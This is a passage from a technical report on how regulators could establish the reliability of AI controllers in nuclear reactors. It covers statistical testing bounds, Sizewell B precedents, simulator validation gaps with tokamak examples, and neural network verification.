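The fleet of 100 reactors would face 400 demands in 40 years. Once the AI has passed 46,050 tests, the chance that it would handle all 400 demands is 99.1 percent. That number would be more useful to a minister or a local resident than a confidence bound, but it depends on the starting assumption about p.

### After one failure

If the AI fails one of its 46,050 tests, the bound rises only from 1.0 to about 1.4 in 10,000. Restoring the original claim would take about 66,400 runs in total, with no further failure. For a claim of 1 in 1,000, Littlewood and Wright give a total of 6,636 runs with one failure, compared with 4,603 with none.

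A regulator is unlikely to let the developer just carry on, because a safety system with a known fault is unacceptable whatever the average. The developer must correct the fault and test again. It may seem strict to demand the same test from the beginning, but with enough retakes even a bad system will pass. An early failure is also a sign that the system may have other faults. Littlewood and Wright therefore keep the earlier results and calculate how many further runs the corrected system must pass. For 1 in 1,000 at 99 percent confidence, their rule gives these numbers:

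| Run on which the first failure occurs | Further failure-free runs required |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

The rule assumes that the correction doesn't introduce a new fault. That can be reasonable for a conventional device. Kuball (2024), in *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety*, describes how EDF Energy, which runs Britain's nuclear plants, tested a device that should raise an alarm when strain changes by more than 60 units in seven seconds. In more than 3,000 tests, it missed some changes that were only just fast enough to require an alarm. The device was rounding its time setting down to a multiple of five seconds, which was undocumented. EDF's engineers changed the setting and ran new tests, with no failures.

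A learned policy has no such setting, so its developer would probably add similar cases to the training data and retrain, which could change every weight and affect behaviour in unrelated situations. Littlewood points out that the harm from a bad correction has no upper limit, and says the conservative course is to treat the corrected program as new. A regulator could combine this with Littlewood and Wright's rule by requiring the full number of failure-free runs after any retraining, or more if the rule gives a higher number.

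The developer could also leave the weights unchanged and exclude the situation the AI failed to handle from the operating envelope. But a person or another system would then have to take over in that situation.

### Sizewell B

The best nuclear precedent is Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in England. Its primary protection system runs about 100,000 lines of software, and a much simpler hard-wired system backs it up. Together they have prime responsibility for the first 30 minutes of an emergency, and the operators can't override their shutdown actions in that time. An AI would need roughly this kind of authority to replace the crew in the opening minutes of an accident.

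The owner originally wanted to claim a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for the software. According to Littlewood, the experts agreed that the evidence supported only 1 in 1,000, and a second look at the plant's safety case showed that this was enough. The lower figure was enough because the plant also had a hard-wired backup. ONR puts the requirement for the two systems together at 1 in 10 million, typically 1 in 1,000 for the software and 1 in 10,000 for the backup.

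Published accounts differ on how many statistical tests the Sizewell B software went through. Littlewood writes that 99 percent confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 demands takes 46,000 failure-free demands, and that "such a test was conducted" for Sizewell. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) reports 5,000 simulated demands, in support of a rate of 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Wright also describe a test of 5,000 demands on the protection software of a reactor they don't name. The lower figure is more likely, because it fits the claim that the experts accepted, and Littlewood may only have meant a test of the same type. Sizewell B is therefore a precedent for demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but only a weak precedent for demonstrating a lower one.

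Littlewood and Wright's unnamed reactor seems almost certain to be Sizewell B. If so, the owner volunteered the statistical test and the licensing decision didn't depend on it. The regulator relied on qualitative arguments, including how the developers had produced the software and an unusually large analysis of its code. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, describe an earlier programme of tests as part of the safety demonstration. Those are probably the tests that Littlewood says were too unrepresentative of real demands to support a reliability figure. A learned policy has no readable code to analyse, so its approval would have to depend much more on statistical tests than Sizewell B's did.

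The plan for Hinkley Point C, now under construction in Somerset, is more ambitious. When the reactor design was under review, its developers proposed 5,000 tests on the real equipment and, according to ONR, possibly 50,000 on a simulator for research. By 2017 the plan was to run 50,000 tests on the final software, which would support a claimed failure probability of 1 in 10,000 with 99 percent confidence. When ONR inspected the work in March 2024, an earlier version of the software was still in functional testing in Germany (ONR, 2024).

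Most statistical testing in the industry has more modest aims. EDF showed that a set of motor protection relays would fail less than once in 100 demands. According to Kuball, the tests cost £50,000 to £70,000 and took about two years, partly because of the pandemic. Statistical tests can be worth doing even without a reliability figure at the end. Bristol's researchers tried them on control software for a turret that had already passed the industry's standard tests, and found faults the standard tests had missed.

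### What the formula takes for granted

The formula is simple because the difficult work falls to whoever designs the tests. Bishop and Povyakalo list several assumptions from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety electronics. Three of them are especially awkward for an AI, as is the further assumption that the controller doesn't change after the tests.

**The tests follow the operational profile.** This profile describes how often each situation arises in real use. For a protection system, engineers list the events that should cause a trip, estimate how often each occurs, and model what the plant does next. For an AI that replaces the crew, they would also need the frequencies of stuck valves, false readings, maintenance mistakes and all their combinations. If they estimated that one combination occurs in 1 emergency in 1,000, it would appear only about 46 times in 46,050 runs. Even if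 the AI passed all 46, its failure rate in that situation could still be nearly 10 percent, at 99 percent confidence. If the combination actually occurred in 1 emergency in 100, the AI's overall failure probability could be about 1 in 1,000, ten times the claimed probability.

**The runs are independent.** A protection system resets after every trip, so each test can start from the same state, as ONR requires. A frozen policy with no memory can do the same. But a language model that keeps a record of its shift might respond differently at the end of a busy night than with an empty record. Each run would need its own realistic history, drawn at random, which might make the two-hour tests much longer.

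**Something detects every failure.** When a protection system is tested with a simulated emergency, the right response is nearly always to trip the reactor. A crew can often handle an emergency acceptably in several ways, so a scoring program would have to judge results, such as whether the fuel stayed covered and how much radioactive steam escaped. If the program missed half of the failures, 46,050 apparent passes would support a claim of only 1 in 5,000. EDF once tested a new relief-valve controller by comparing it with a model and with the old controller. The tests revealed a configuration problem caused by a lack of information about the new device's control algorithm. This method doesn't suit an AI that is supposed to act differently from its predecessor.

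**The controller stays the same.** In 1998, Littlewood and colleagues considered neural networks too undependable for the most safety-critical uses, partly because the past record of a system that keeps learning is not a reliable guide to its future behaviour. Freezing the weights removes that objection. Any later change to the weights, the instructions or the surrounding software would reset the count of tests to zero. Once the scenarios and the scoring program exist, repeating the whole test could take four days of computing, whereas EDF's relay tests took about six months to run and analyse.

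### Controllers that never stop

A feedwater controller works continuously, so it has no natural demands to count. Its reliability is a rate, λ, of failures per hour. If the rate is constant, the chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), and the time needed to support a claim is

t = ln(1 / (1 − C)) / λ

or about 4.6/λ at 99 percent confidence.

ONR's range for such systems is one dangerous failure in 10 years to one in 10,000 years. Demonstrating the least demanding rate would take 46 years of simulated operation without a failure, or 17 days with 1,000 copies running at once. The most demanding would take 46,000 years, or 46 years with 1,000 copies. Even if the 35-day trial on the Japanese distillation column was flawless, it would rule out only failure rates above about 48 a year.

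ONR says that statistical testing doesn't apply to continuous systems. Its guide doesn't explain why, but one hour of operation is clearly not independent of the hour before. The developer might get around this by treating each disturbance as a demand. They would start the plant in a random but realistic state, stop a pump or change the power, and check whether the controller coped. The formula for demands would then apply. Short runs would miss a slow problem, such as a valve that sticks a little more each week, so some very long runs would be necessary too.

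Some industries require far lower failure rates. Aircraft flight-control systems may have to fail less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years, without a failure. A million simulators running in parallel could finish in about six months, but nobody could know whether they were accurate about events too rare for anyone to have seen. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods can't establish such low rates, whether the software is a single program or several that back each other up.

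Littlewood and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini came to a similar view in 1993 by a Bayesian argument. If an assessor starts with no opinion about λ, then after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a year of perfect operation justifies only 50% confidence in another perfect year. An assessor with other good evidence could reasonably be more optimistic, but the added confidence would come from that evidence.

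Correcting faults as testing finds them doesn't solve the problem either. Testing finds the common faults first, so each correction tends to improve reliability less than the one before. Littlewood cites data on several large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only about once in 5,000 years. A developer who kept retraining a policy on its failures would probably see the same diminishing improvement.

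Aviation regulators have accepted software for these roles without measuring its failure rate, relying on strict development practices. Airliners' safety records suggest that those practices were sufficient, though Littlewood notes that nobody had shown this beforehand. Developers of learned policies have no comparable record, so a nuclear regulator shouldn't accept a claim of one failure in a billion hours from them.

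### Getting more from fewer tests

A developer can save many tests by testing difficult situations more often than they occur in real operation and correcting for this. In importance sampling, the developer draws each test x from a harsher profile q(x) instead of the real one, f(x), and weights each failure by f(x)/q(x). The estimated failure probability is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of tests.

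For example, suppose a frozen level sensor accompanies 1 emergency in 1,000, and the AI fails in 10 percent of those cases. This adds 1 in 10,000 to its overall failure probability. In 1,000 ordinary tests, the sensor would be frozen about once, and the AI would probably pass. If the developer instead freezes the sensor in half of the tests, the AI will fail about 50 times. Each failure is then weighted by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, because the fault is rarer in real emergencies than in the tests. The estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 0.0001, which matches the true 1 in 10,000.

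This method requires someone to know which situations are difficult. If the AI passed all 1,000 tests, the 500 with a frozen sensor would show that this fault adds less than about 1 in 100,000 to the AI's overall failure rate. But the 500 ordinary tests would show only that the AI fails in less than about 1 percent of ordinary emergencies. To show that this rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer would still need about 46,000 ordinary tests. The weights also depend on f(x), so an error in the estimate of how often sensors freeze would cause a proportional error in the result.

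Splitting is another way to reach rare failures. The developer defines stages on the way to an accident, such as water levels of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and starts many new runs from each stage that an earlier run reached. If 1 run in 10 reaches each successive stage, the probability of reaching the fourth is 1 in 10,000, which a few thousand runs can estimate. Splitting suits failures in which the controller gradually loses control of the water level. It would do little to reveal that an AI might suddenly switch off a healthy injection pump, because that failure has no earlier stages.

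Using two different AIs, either of which could handle the emergency alone, would greatly reduce the testing needed if their failures were independent. The developer could show a failure rate of 1 in 100 for each with 459 tests and multiply the two rates, reaching 1 in 10,000 after 918 tests. Bishop and Povyakalo calculate what the tests support without assuming independence. In the worst case, both AIs fail in exactly the same situations, and the bound depends on the total number of tests on the pair. The developer would then need about 23,000 tests on each, as many in total as for one AI. Using two may still make the plant safer, but the tests can't show by how much.

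An ONR research report found that no single method can estimate software reliability accurately, so it makes sense to combine test results with other evidence. Conservative Bayesian inference is a cautious way to do this, and researchers have applied it to road tests of self-driving cars. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a starting probability for every possible value of p, which no assessor has. The conservative version needs only a partial opinion, such as "I am 90 percent sure that p is below 1 in 100,000", and assumes the worst about everything the assessor hasn't specified.

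Let θ be that starting confidence, p₁ the value in the opinion, and p₀ the target. In the worst case, a good AI has a failure probability of exactly p₁ and a bad one is only just above p₀, where it is hardest to catch. After n passes, the confidence that the AI meets the target is at least

θ(1 − p₁)ⁿ / [θ(1 − p₁)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p₀)ⁿ]

With θ = 0.9, p₁ = 0.00001 and p₀ = 0.0001, about 27,000 passed tests are enough for 99 percent confidence, compared with 46,050 from the zero-failure formula. Raising θ to 0.95 reduces the number to about 18,000.

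The reduction in tests comes entirely from the assessor's starting opinion. For conventional protection software, an assessor could base that opinion on the development records, an analysis of the code and the history of similar systems. It is hard to justify 90 percent for a learned policy, because nobody can trace its code and no similar policy has run a power reactor. An assessor who started at only 50 percent would need about 51,000 passes, more than the plain formula requires.

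## How far do simulator results hold for the real plant?

A reliability bound from 46,050 simulated emergencies applies to the real plant only if the AI would do as well there as in the simulator. Engineers call the difference in performance the simulation gap. Part of the gap arises because the nuclear industry built its simulators to train people and analyse accidents, not to test AI controllers.

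### Training simulators and safety codes

A full-scope training simulator reproduces a particular plant's control room and runs in real time, so a valve that takes 20 seconds to open in the plant also takes 20 seconds in the simulator. It has to cover every system the crew can see or operate. A safety-analysis code, such as RELAP5 or the NRC's TRACE, is narrower in scope. It calculates the flow of water and steam and the temperature of the fuel in a chosen accident, and may take hours to simulate a few minutes of it. The analyst usually writes the crew's actions into the input beforehand. Some newer training simulators run a fast version of a safety code, so the two types overlap.

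The US standard for training simulators is ANSI/ANS-3.5. The current edition, ANSI's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (2018), covers simulators for exactly those two purposes. An early draft shows what kind of accuracy the standard is about. Elliott (1980), in *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training*, proposed these limits:

- Critical values, such as reactor power, primary pressure and feedwater flow, agree with the plant to within 2 percent.
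- Other values on the panels agree to within 10 percent, or closely enough not to detract from training.
- At steady full power, the calculated values drift by no more than 2 percent in an hour.
- In a disturbance, values change in the right direction, by the right amount and at the right time, without breaking the laws of physics.
- Alarms and reactor trips occur only when the plant would have them.

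A similar standard for coal and gas power plants allows critical values to differ by up to 2 percent of the instrument's range, according to Emerson Automation Experts' *Practical Requirements for Dynamic Simulator Accuracy*.

Two simulated values can each be within 2 percent of the plant's while the difference between them is much further off, and an AI may depend on that difference. In a typical pressurised water reactor, water leaves the core at about 325°C and would boil at about 345°C, a margin of about 20°C. If the simulated temperature is 2 percent too low and the simulated pressure 2 percent too high, both values pass the test, but the margin looks about 8°C, or 40 percent, larger than it is. After a tube rupture, this margin is one factor in deciding whether to stop the injection pumps.

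NRC rules also require owners to keep testing a simulator against the actual or predicted behaviour of its plant. But the requirement covers only the conditions "to which the simulator has been designed to respond", according to the NRC staff draft *Nuclear Power Plant Simulation Facilities for Use in Operator Training, License Examinations* (2022). An AI could take the simulated plant into other conditions, where the simulator may still produce believable numbers.

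Safety codes have stronger evidence behind them. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.203, from 2005, describes how to develop and assess one. For a small coolant leak, the process goes roughly like this:

1. Choose the result that matters, such as the highest fuel temperature, and rank the physical processes by how much they affect it.
2. Collect experiments on the important processes. Some isolate a single process, such as boiling in a heated channel, and others reproduce a whole reactor system at reduced size.
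3. Build the code and document its equations.
4. Compare its predictions with the experiments, and judge whether it is accurate enough for a full-size plant. If it isn't, go back and improve it.

The last judgement is difficult because a small reactor doesn't behave exactly like a large one. Japan's Large Scale Test Facility has the full height of a pressurised water reactor but 1/48 of the volume. Keeping the height preserves the force that makes water circulate without pumps, but the narrower vessel has about seven times as much wall for each litre of water, so heat in the walls has a larger effect. Analysts have to show that such distortions don't invalidate the comparison.

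This validation covers particular accidents and particular responses to them. If an AI opened and closed a relief valve 50 times in ten minutes, which no procedure calls for, someone would have to check whether the experiments still applied.

### Why an AI needs a better model than a trainee

Elliott's draft says that an operator "shall not observe a difference" between the simulator's indications and the plant's, within the accuracy limits. That is a sensible aim for training people, who can learn the right response from a simulator whose pump is slightly too strong and then adjust to the real one. A learned policy receives the readings to many decimal places and has only the simulator's data on how pumps behave, so its actions may depend on differences that an operator would not notice.

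Training also favors the policy that scores best in the simulator, and the highest score may come from an error in the model. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) use the term "model exploitation" for when a policy does well in simulation because of such an error and then fails on the real system. For example, if a simulator overstated how quickly the pressurizer's spray lowers the pressure, a policy could learn to let the pressure rise dangerously high before turning on the spray.

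Even random simulator errors matter when a training program searches for the highest-scoring strategy. Suppose the program compares 1,000 strategies that are equally good on the real plant, and the simulator misjudges each one's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. The top strategy will look about 6.5 points better than it is, because the program picks the one whose score is most overestimated. Testing that strategy again in the same simulator won't reveal the problem, since the simulator will repeat the error.

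An AI could also learn to recognize failures by features that exist only in the simulator. Suppose a failed level sensor in the simulator repeats its last value exactly, while a failed sensor in the plant still shows electrical noise. A policy could learn to discount only perfectly constant readings. It would then pass every simulated test with a failed sensor but rely on a failed sensor in the plant.

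### Where the gap comes from

The examples below use a large pressurised water reactor.

| Source of the gap | What a simulator might leave out | What the AI might do |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified physics | Bubbles in a steam generator expand when its pressure falls, so the level can rise while the generator is losing water | Cut the feedwater when it should add more |
| Drifting or failed sensors | The same deposits make two flow meters read high | Trust both because they agree |
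| Delay | The sensor, computer and valve take time to respond | Correct too hard and too late |
| Worn valves | A valve sticks, then jumps when the command has changed enough | Keep pushing, then overshoot |
| Maintenance states | A technician has closed off a backup pump | Rely on a pump that can't deliver water |
| Multiple failures | A fire damages a pump's cables and the wiring of its instruments | Misread the situation while it has less equipment to use |
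| Severe accidents | Melting fuel blocks the flow, and sensors go beyond their range | Act on calculations that few experiments support |

Delay is easy to follow through to a control error. Suppose the water in a steam generator is e centimetres above its proper level, and a policy changes the feedwater flow in proportion to e. In a simulator where the flow responds at once, the error follows

de/dt = −a·e

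where a is the strength of the correction. A larger a removes the error faster, so training will favour one. If a is 0.1 per second, a 10-centimetre error shrinks to half a centimetre in 30 seconds.

On the real plant, suppose the sensor, computer and valve together add a delay of τ seconds. The policy is then responding to old information:

de/dt = −a·e(t − τ)

The level settles only if a·τ is less than π/2 (about 1.57). With a delay of 20 seconds, a·τ is 2, and nothing in the simulator favoured a gentler policy that would have kept it lower. A level that had been steady at 10 centimetres too high would be 15 centimetres too low after 30 seconds and 21 centimetres too high after about 68. The swings would keep growing until something else stopped them, probably the protection system.

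The simulator used to train the Three Mile Island operators had a more serious omission. The Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found that this simulator, at Babcock & Wilcox, could not show the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell, which happened in the accident because water in the core was boiling.

More practice on that simulator would only have reinforced the false lesson that a high level means plenty of water. An AI could have passed any number of tests on it and still have turned down the injection pumps in the real accident.

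Elliott, who managed training services at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote his draft less than a year later. It requires simulated leaks to include a "demonstration of saturation condition", in which the reactor's water reaches its boiling point. It also lists the loss of both normal and emergency feedwater. The industry had learned from the accident to add these conditions. According to the NRC, its regulations still didn't require a simulator of the operators' own plant when the revised standard came out in 1981. The agency later required plant owners to have an acceptable simulation facility by May 1991.

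### Why more runs don't close the gap

Suppose that the probability of any kind of outcome differs by at most d between the simulator and the plant. Failure is one kind of outcome, so

p(real) ≤ p(simulated) + d

If tests show that the simulated failure probability is at most 0.0001, and d is 0.01, the real probability may be as high as 0.0101. More tests reduce only the 0.0001.

| Simulated emergencies without a failure | Simulated failure probability, at 99% confidence | Bound for the plant if d is 0.01 |
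|---|---|---|
| 459 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 4,603 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 46,050 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| 460,515 | 0.00001 | 0.01001 |

Going from the second row to the last takes 100 times as many runs and improves the bound by about 9 percent.

This bound is pessimistic, because it allows the whole discrepancy to consist of failures. Many differences between a simulator and a plant are harmless, and a regulator can discount these by using a margin. Let L be the fuel temperature that counts as failure. Suppose the simulator's error in the peak temperature exceeds some margin m in only a share δ of emergencies. Then

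p(real) ≤ P(simulated peak above L − m) + δ

The examiner would count any run that came within m degrees of the limit as a failure, so errors smaller than m would no longer matter. But δ remains, and if the developer can only show that it is below 1 in 1,000, no number of runs will support a claim better than 1 in 1,000.

Small errors can also add up, because the AI's next input depends on what its last action did. If the simulator's result at each step differs from the plant's by at most ε, measured the same way as d, then after n steps the two can differ by up to n·ε. A two-hour emergency with one decision per second has 7,200 steps, so guaranteeing a d of 0.0001 this way would require an ε below 1.4 in 100 million. A good controller often corrects small errors before they grow, so the real discrepancy may be far smaller, but this would need to be shown.

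Measuring d directly is very hard, because showing by experiment that simulated and real failure rates agree to within 1 in 10,000 would take roughly as many real emergencies as the simulator was supposed to replace. The estimate has to come mostly from physics, component tests and comparisons between the simulator and the plant in ordinary conditions.

### Learned controllers on real machines

Some of the best measurements of the gap between simulator and real machine come from fusion experiments. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold a very hot gas, or plasma. An experiment, called a shot, often lasts only seconds. If a controller loses control of the plasma, the shot ends and the machine may be damaged, but there is no large store of decay heat to remove. Researchers can therefore try control policies that nobody would try on a power reactor.

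Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, trained a policy for a tokamak run by the Chinese company ENN. Their simulator let the plasma move but not change shape. In a simulation without noise, the policy kept the plasma's current within 2 kiloamps of a 495-kiloamp target and its horizontal position within 5 millimetres of its target. In a real shot, over a 300-millisecond steady period, the current was off by 6 kiloamps on average and 32 at worst, and the position by 5 millimetres on average and 17 at worst. The existing PID controller did worse on position, with an average error of 16 millimetres in a comparable shot.

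The bigger problem was that the policy could not fully sustain plasmas with a divertor, an arrangement in which magnetic fields shape the plasma's edge and steer the exhaust away. Guo and colleagues had trained it for plasmas that touch a solid surface inside the machine. They attribute the problem to the rigid model, which leaves out changes in the plasma's shape.

*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a second team's work on the same machine. The team reports that while the plasma current was steady, its policy usually held the plasma within 1 to 5 millimetres of its target, about as well as PID control and with less control effort from the coils. In one shot the policy kept controlling the plasma while the current ramped down, and the plasma drifted and oscillated. The team attributes this to a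 mismatch between its model and the changing plasma.

Their simulator also reproduced the existing controller's behavior inaccurately. For one recorded shot, a simulated PID controller tended to lose a plasma that the real controller had kept under control. The simulation matched the record only after the team multiplied the position signal by 2.3 and added noise. Another shot needed a factor of 2.6. A simulator can therefore make a good controller look bad, and a correction that fits one shot may not fit another.

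At the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) found that how they simulated the plasma's temperature during training had a large effect on their plasma-shape controllers. They trained the first controllers on simulated plasmas that cooled during each run. On the real machine, the errors in shape stayed below 2 centimetres at low pressure but grew as the pressure rose. In one strongly heated shot, the coils carried 15 percent less current in total and the plasma's outer edge moved towards the wall. The team trained the next controllers with temperatures that stayed steady within each simulated run but varied between runs, and the errors no longer visibly grew with pressure. These controllers still misplaced the X-point, where the plasma's magnetic boundary crosses itself, by about 4 centimetres vertically and 0.4 horizontally. The team attributes this to not having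 controlled how electric current was distributed near the plasma's edge during training.

Sonker and colleagues, who also worked at DIII-D, trained a model on records of about 18,000 past shots instead of using a physics simulator. They then used the model to train a policy to control the plasma's rotation. In the real shot, the policy responded sensibly when the target changed, but a steady offset remained. Tracking was noticeably better when the team simulated the same shot. One cause was that the model had learned from smooth measurements processed after each shot, while the policy had to use noisier real-time estimates. The model also left out actuator delays. The records covered more than ten years of upgrades, and because of those upgrades, identical commands no longer reproduce an old shot. Some of the heating equipment also had faults on the day, and the rotation near the core jumped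 at one point for reasons the team couldn't explain.

Conventional controllers can have a steady offset too, as one designed from a simplified model did in Xing and colleagues' simulations. The offset largely disappeared when they added an integral term, like the one in the PID rule. The same simple addition might help a learned policy, but it wouldn't have supplied the physics missing from Guo and colleagues' model.

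*Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (Maitan, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) studies a machine that is closer to a plant valve. A neural network trained on recorded data predicted the actuator's behaviour with errors mostly over 100 times smaller than those of the standard equations. The team trained one policy only on this model, and another first in simulation and then on the real machine. Both policies adjusted the settings of a conventional controller, which was also tested with fixed settings. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in newtons when the actuator had to follow a force that varied by up to 300 newtons.

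| Cycles per second | Simulated training only | Further training on the machine | Fixed settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 1.5 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 13.0 | 11.3 | 13.0 |

At the three faster speeds, training on the machine reduced the error by 12 to 14 percent. Some of that reduction may come from the extra training rather than the real hardware. The policy trained only in simulation never clearly beat the fixed settings, even though the model it trained on was very accurate. Maitan and colleagues don't report how well that policy tracked in simulation, so the size of the gap between simulation and the machine is unknown.

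They also built a safety filter that corrected commands likely to make the machine unstable. It worked at moderate controller settings and failed at very high ones. They suggest that the filter's training data had too little noise, or that the filter acted too slowly at 100 times a second. Other runtime guards built from a learned model could have the same weakness, because the guard and the policy may be wrong in the same conditions.

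In most of these cases, the gap made control less accurate, but the controller kept working, at least near its training conditions. However, the experiments amount to dozens of short runs. They can reveal an error of a few millimetres or a persistent offset, but they provide almost no evidence about a failure that would occur once in 10,000 emergencies.

### What the remedies can do

Developers can vary the simulator's parameters from run to run, a method called domain randomisation. Training then maximises the average of J(θ, ξ) over many values of ξ, the uncertain parameters such as delay, friction and sensor noise. In the feedwater example, training with delays from 0 to 30 seconds would keep a below about 0.05, so the policy would stay stable at every delay but correct errors more slowly.

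Randomisation works well for quantities known to be uncertain. It wouldn't have helped at Three Mile Island, because no setting of that simulator made the level rise as the pressure fell. A developer's stated range can also be misleading. Subbotin and colleagues' first controllers trained with a wide range of starting temperatures, but the plasma then cooled, so they trained mostly at low pressures. A regulator should therefore ask which conditions actually occurred in training, and look at the worst results across the range as well as the average.

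Several simulators are better than one if they make different mistakes. Sonker and colleagues trained their policy by switching between 25 models, but all 25 had learned from the same records with the same type of network. Disagreement among the models is a useful sign that the data are thin, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate, because an error in the records would affect them all. An applicant could instead train a policy on one simulator and test it on another, built by a different team with different equations. If the policy fails on the second, it is fragile or at least one of the simulators is wrong. But if both teams calibrated their simulators with the same few experiments, the simulators could still share an error.

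In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real control computer, and sometimes real sensors and valves, run with a simulated plant. For the feedwater policy, engineers could connect the plant's own computer and a worn valve from storage to a simulated steam generator, then measure the 20-second delay directly. Such a test can also find rounding and timing faults, like the one EDF's engineers found in their strain alarm. In a simpler check before their experiments, Guo and colleagues found that their policy never took more than 0.413 milliseconds to respond, within a control cycle of 1 millisecond. Hardware-in-the-loop tests remove simulation errors for the parts that are real, but the core is still simulated, so they can't correct errors in its physics.

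Recorded plant events can test both the AI and the simulator. Developers can feed the recorded measurements to the AI and compare its commands with the crew's. But once the AI's commands differ from the crew's, the recording can't show what would have happened next. A test that is often more informative is to give the simulator the recorded commands and see whether it reproduces the event. Guo and colleagues did this with one shot. The simulated current and horizontal position followed the record closely, but the vertical position and some coil currents did not. The same shot also supplied the starting state for training, so a different shot would have been a harder test.

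The 2009 edition of ANSI/ANS-3.5 added a section on testing simulators after plant events, according to the NRC draft. But serious events are rare, and even ordinary disturbances are becoming less common. The foreword to the 2018 edition notes that many plants now run steadily for a whole fuel cycle, which gives operators less experience of other conditions (American Nuclear Society, 2018). Steady operation also gives engineers fewer chances to check whether their simulator matches the plant during a disturbance.

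A developer can register the simulator's predictions before a plant test, which guards against explaining away a mismatch afterwards and adjusting the model until it fits. For a planned change from 80 to 60 percent power, the developer would file ranges for the lowest water level, the peak pressure and the AI's valve movements, and the regulator would compare them with the result. If the ranges are meant to hold 90 percent of the time, about 18 of 20 predictions should be right. If the ranges are sound and the predictions independent, the chance that 14 or fewer are right is only about 1 percent. Sonker and colleagues cite "predict-first" experiments that fusion researchers ran at TCV, a Swiss tokamak.

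Of all these remedies, registered predictions probably give the most trustworthy estimate of the gap, because they test the simulator, the policy and the developer's confidence together. But they are limited to tests that are safe to run, and success at moving between two power levels provides little evidence about a core that is boiling dry.

### What to ask about the simulator

A regulator could treat the simulator as part of the evidence that needs approval, separately from the AI. The applicant could reasonably have to provide:

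- **A map of the validated conditions.** It would list the experiments and plant records behind each part of the operating envelope, including equipment that is out for maintenance. If a part has none, the applicant should remove it from the envelope or justify it in another way.
- **Errors in the quantities the AI uses.** These include differences, such as the margin to boiling, and rates of change. A 2 percent agreement on each panel reading isn't enough.
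- **Checks on the AI's own runs.** An independent team would take a random sample of runs, plus those that came closest to a limit, and repeat them in a validated safety code. This is the most direct way to catch a policy that exploits an error.
- **Events the developer hasn't used.** The simulator should reproduce them without new adjustments. If it needs a correction factor for each event, the applicant should disclose every factor.
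- **Registered predictions**, with the misses as well as the successes.
- **A record of upkeep.** Elliott's draft gave simulator owners up to 18 months to replace predicted data with measurements from the plant. The 2009 standard requires tests of the simulated core in every fuel cycle, but leaves the method to each site, as the American Nuclear Society has confirmed. An AI that learned from last year's valve needs a quicker update than either.

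The applicant should also state and defend a value for d, or for the margin m and the share δ, in the safety case next to the test results. If the applicant can defend only a discrepancy of 1 in 100, the claim for the AI should be no better than about 1 in 100, however many simulated emergencies it has passed.

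## What can mathematical proof and independent protection contribute?

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range, including inputs never tested in a simulator. Independent protection lowers the reliability the AI needs. For an AI that runs a plant in normal operation, this protection matters more than proof.

### Checking every input in a range

Neural network verification starts from a property, which consists of a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. If f is the trained network, the claim to check is

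f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X

A verification program either proves the claim, finds a counterexample (an input in X whose output is outside Y), or runs out of time.

For example, take a feedwater policy with one input and two units. The input x is how far the water level is below its target, in centimetres, and the output u is the valve opening in percent:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 4)

u = 50 + 3h₁ − 2h₂

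Each unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The property is that the valve opens no more than 75 percent for any x between −10 and 10.

The simplest method calculates the range of possible values at each step of the network from the ranges at the previous step. Here h₁ must be between 0 and 10, and h₂ between 0 and 6. Combining the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂ gives an upper bound on u of 50 + 30 − 0 = 80, so the method cannot rule out values above 75. But no single input x makes h₁ equal 10 and h₂ equal 0. The bound is too high because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although both depend on x.

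The program can then split the problem into two cases. For x up to 4, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 4, so u is at most 62. For x from 4 to 10, both units are active and the formula simplifies to u = 58 + x, which is at most 68. Both bounds are below 75, so the property holds for every input in the range. If the limit had been 65 percent, the program would have found a counterexample at x = 10, where u is 68.

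Splitting also makes large networks hard to verify. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of units, because each unit can be active or inactive. A network with 300 units could have as many as 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Practical programs keep better track of how the units depend on the inputs, so they have to split only a few units.

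### From ACAS Xu to current tools

The best-known test case is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The prototype used 45 small neural networks. Each one took five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and advised either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that could verify properties of these networks, which were about ten times larger than earlier methods could analyse. One such property was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and getting closer.

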